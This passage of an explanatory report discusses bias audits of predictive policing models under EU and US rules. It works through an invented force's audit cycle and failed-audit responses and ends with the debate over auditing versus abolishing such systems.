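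- Under the same article, forces must monitor the system, report risks to the supplier and the authorities, and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. They need not report sensitive operational data.

Article 26 also requires users to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for a comparison with the same season the previous year, and far too short for a model like OxRec, whose predictions take up to two years to check.

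These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union adopted an amending regulation that postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that adopts a person-based model in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the monitoring duties apply.

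The July regulation also makes it easier to measure demographic disparities. Makers and users of high-risk systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if they cannot detect or correct bias without it. This permission does not require users to look for bias. Anyone who processes the data must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An auditor comparing results over several years should therefore save the group totals before deleting the individual records.

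### American guidance and city ordinances

No federal statute requires a local police department to audit a crime forecast for bias. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that encourages organisations to measure and manage the risks of AI, but police departments are not required to follow it. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if it did not meet the minimum requirements. The memorandum could cover systems run by the Department of Homeland Security, but not those of a city police department.

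Some cities have binding rules. Oakland's surveillance ordinance requires annual reports on each approved technology, including where the city used it and the race of the people it affected, although a privacy commission can waive the requirement to report race. New York's POST Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, including a statement on possible disparate impacts, and an inspector general checks compliance. The NYPD's policy on its data analysis tools includes such a statement but no measurements.

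Other rules replace audits with bans. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020 unless the city council finds that a technology will not perpetuate bias. Oakland banned it in 2021, but its definition leaves out software that only maps past crime, so police there may still use heat maps.

### One audit cycle

No police force seems to have published a complete cycle of repeated bias audits. Most parts of such a cycle exist somewhere, though often only as advice or proposals.

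| Step | Status in late 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| List all systems in use | Documented practice | Registers in New York and the Netherlands |
| Log model versions and forecasts | Partly advised, otherwise a proposal | College of Policing on supplier upgrades; Ragnedda and Ruiu on contracts that guarantee change logs |
| Log changes in recording rules and reporting channels | Proposal | National statisticians describe such changes, but not their effect on models |
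| Fix measures and benchmarks in advance | Proposal | Semsar and colleagues suggest recording the expected trend |
| Check on a schedule | Advised | College of Policing; the Dutch police reviewed risks yearly but published no bias measurements |
| Check after defined events | Advised for crossed thresholds, a proposal for outside events | College of Policing |
| Have an outsider review the result | Documented practice, mostly as single inspections | Los Angeles, Chicago and the Netherlands |
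| Publish the result | Documented practice for descriptions of systems, a proposal for regular disparity figures | The same registers |
| Name a person who can suspend use | Proposal | College of Policing advises a product manager and holds chief constables responsible |

Suppose Eastmoor, an invented force, uses a burglary model in two districts, Park and Harbour. Each district has 100 burglaries a month, and victims phone the police about 50 of them. The model retrains monthly on the latest three months of records and divides patrols in proportion to recorded burglaries, so each district gets half the patrols. On 1 March the force introduces an online form for reporting crime, and Park residents use it much more than Harbour residents do.

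| Reports per month | Park | Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| By phone, before March | 50 | 50 |
| By phone, from March | 35 | 45 |
| Online, from March | 30 | 5 |
| Total, from March | 65 | 50 |

Eastmoor's inventory of systems lists the model's supplier, its target crimes and every source of its data. The team building the online form can therefore see that reports made through it will affect patrols. *Bridges* gives the force another reason to check the form's effects, because the form is a new policy that appears neutral but may affect groups differently.

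The force keeps a version log of each month's model, its forecasts and the time officers spent in each district. Its contract with the supplier gives an outside auditor access to all of it. Without the February version, nobody could later work out how patrols would have moved if the model had not been retrained.

A change log entry for 1 March records which offences the form accepts and whether staff review the reports before recording a crime. Each crime record also gets a field showing whether it came from a phone call, the form or an officer. This field would let the force separate reported from discovered incidents when it corrects for a feedback loop.

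In January, before anyone can see the results, the auditor chooses the police-to-crime ratio as the main measure and plans to calculate it against residents, recorded burglaries and estimated true burglaries. The auditor will use a range of recording rates to estimate true burglaries. A district fails if the best estimate of its ratio against true burglaries is below 0.95. If only part of the range of estimates is below 0.95, the result is inconclusive.

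By the scheduled check in June, all the training records date from after the launch. Park gets 57% of patrols and Harbour 43%. The ratio of patrol share to share of recorded burglaries is 1 in both districts, so the model would pass a check that used only this benchmark.

Eastmoor's rules require an extra check whenever the force changes how people report crime, so the auditor also compares the reporting channels. Phone reports in Park fell by 15 a month, while 30 reports arrived online, so about half of the online reports seem to have replaced phone calls and the other half were additional. The total in Harbour did not change.

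The additional reports could still reflect more burglaries in Park. The auditor therefore checks emergency calls about burglaries in progress, which the form does not accept. Park has averaged 12 such calls a month for years and has 36 in the three months after the launch, which is the same rate. If burglary had risen by 30%, the chance of 36 or fewer calls would be only about 7%. The form could also ask victims whether they would have phoned without it. Both sources would be imperfect, but together they could make a change in reporting a much more likely explanation than a rise in burglary.

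If Park and Harbour had equal recording rates before March, Park's rate is now 65% and Harbour's is still 50%. Harbour's ratio against true crime is then 0.87, which is a fail. Harbour fails once Park's recording rate is about 10% higher than its own, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact figures.

Other events should trigger a check, such as a new target crime, a change in counting rules, a software upgrade or a police scandal that may reduce calls. The force should list these events in advance and adjust its statistical tests for the extra checks. Otherwise, an official who dislikes a result could keep ordering new audits until one passed.

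Someone outside the force repeats the calculation from the saved data. Eastmoor then publishes its decision, the ratios for both districts, the range of recording rates, and the evidence about reporting. It can do this without revealing upcoming patrol locations.

One senior officer should have written authority to stop retraining or withdraw the forecasts without the supplier's consent. This should be someone other than the product manager, who may be reluctant to declare their own project a failure. The officer also needs a plan for assigning patrols without the forecasts. The College of Policing advises forces to map how stopping one AI system would affect others.

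### What to do after a failed audit

In Eastmoor, the obvious technical responses lead to quite different patrols. The true number of burglaries is still equal in the two districts.

| Response | Harbour's share of patrols | Harbour's ratio, true crime |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the new records | 43% | 0.87 |
| Return to the February model | 50% | 1.00 |
| Leave out online reports | 56% | 1.13 |
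| Reweight by the correct recording rates | 50% | 1.00 |
| Reweight, but put Park's rate at 75% | 54% | 1.07 |

Leaving out online reports to undo the change creates the opposite disparity, because some Park residents who used to phone now report online. Returning to the February model works for the moment, but if burglary in Harbour later rose to 150 a month, the old model would still send Harbour half the patrols, and Harbour's ratio would fall to 0.83. Reweighting, which divides each district's records by its estimated recording rate, would adapt to the rise. It is the best of these responses if the force has good estimates, but it needs new ones whenever reporting changes again. Retraining alone is right only when offending has moved while recording has stayed the same.

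Another option is to build a fairness penalty into the model. George Mohler and colleagues (2018), including another of PredPol's founders, describe one in *A Penalized Likelihood Method for Balancing Accuracy and Fairness in Predictive Policing*. An ordinary aftershock model chooses the parameters that make the recorded crimes most probable. Theirs, in outline, maximises

$$\log L - \gamma D$$

where $L$ is the probability of the recorded crimes under the model, and $D$ measures how far each group's share of patrols is from its share of the population. The number $\gamma$ sets how much accuracy the force will give up to reduce that gap. If $\gamma$ is zero, the result is the ordinary model.

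Unlike the other responses, a strong penalty keeps each group's share of patrols nearly constant even when reporting changes, because its target comes from census data. But the target assumes that police should be distributed by population, which can make protection worse. In the four-district city used earlier to compare benchmarks, group A makes up 40% of residents and suffers 50% of burglaries, if we divide each district's burglaries between the groups by population. By the same method, group A gets 45.6% of patrols, which is already less than its share of burglaries, and the penalty would push that towards 40%. The same target is easier to defend for stops and searches, where residents may see police attention mainly as a burden.

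Dropping a crime type, such as drug offences, from the model helps if that type caused the failure. But the remaining crimes have their own geographic pattern, and in the Baltimore simulations the choice of target crimes was enough to reverse the racial direction of the shift in patrols. The force should therefore audit the reduced model as if it were new.

Withdrawing the model is the only response certain to remove its errors. It makes sense when the force cannot explain a serious disparity, cannot obtain the data to correct it or, like the Dutch police with CAS, cannot show that the system is useful enough to repair. But if Eastmoor replaced its model with an analyst's map of recorded burglaries, the map would show 65 in Park and 50 in Harbour, and patrols might still go to the same places.

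### Auditing or abolition

Some critics oppose predictive policing for reasons that a better audit would not address. The British MP Siân Berry proposed an amendment to ban it and argued that accuracy and bias "are not the only reason" to oppose it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing*. On this view, such systems infringe human rights even when they treat every group alike. During the drafting of the AI Act, the campaign group Fair Trials welcomed a proposal for a broader ban based on human dignity and the presumption of innocence. Reducing the racial gap in scores does not answer that objection if police still watch people because of a predicted risk that they will commit a crime.

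Audits could even make abolition harder. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn of "bias laundering", in which an institution chooses what to predict, an auditor checks only how well the system predicts it, and the public takes the result as proof of fairness. Their example is an American health algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on White patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. A better measure of need would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Similarly, a policing model that predicts recorded crime can pass an audit that checks its predictions only against recorded crime.

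However, the example also supports auditing, because outside researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with patients' health. An audit is more likely to legitimise a bad system if the auditors accept the developer's benchmark and have no power to stop the system. Liberty, a British civil-rights group, tries to prevent both problems with its petition *Demand Limits on Police AI*, which calls for independent testing before use, continuous monitoring and a ban on systems found to be unsafe or discriminatory.

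Defenders of auditing reply that banning the software does not end unequal policing, since Semsar and colleagues found disparities with ordinary hot-spot maps too. Officers' habits are harder to inspect than a saved forecast. A city that banned the software and stopped collecting the data might have the same disparity and less evidence of it.

This reply is strong for place-based models but much weaker for person-based ones. Police have to send patrols somewhere, but they do not have to give every resident a risk score, and Los Angeles did not need another list of people to replace LASER. Even for patrol maps, the reply is a better argument for auditing all deployment than for keeping the software, because a city can ban crime forecasts and still publish where officers go, whom they stop and how quickly they answer calls.

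Past cases do not show whether audits prolong the use of bad systems. The LAPD dropped PredPol about a year after its inspector general found too little data to judge it, while the Dutch police kept CAS for more than three years after auditors found that nobody was checking it for bias. Neither force had published regular measurements of disparity, so these cases do not show what a force would do if its system kept failing the force's own audits.
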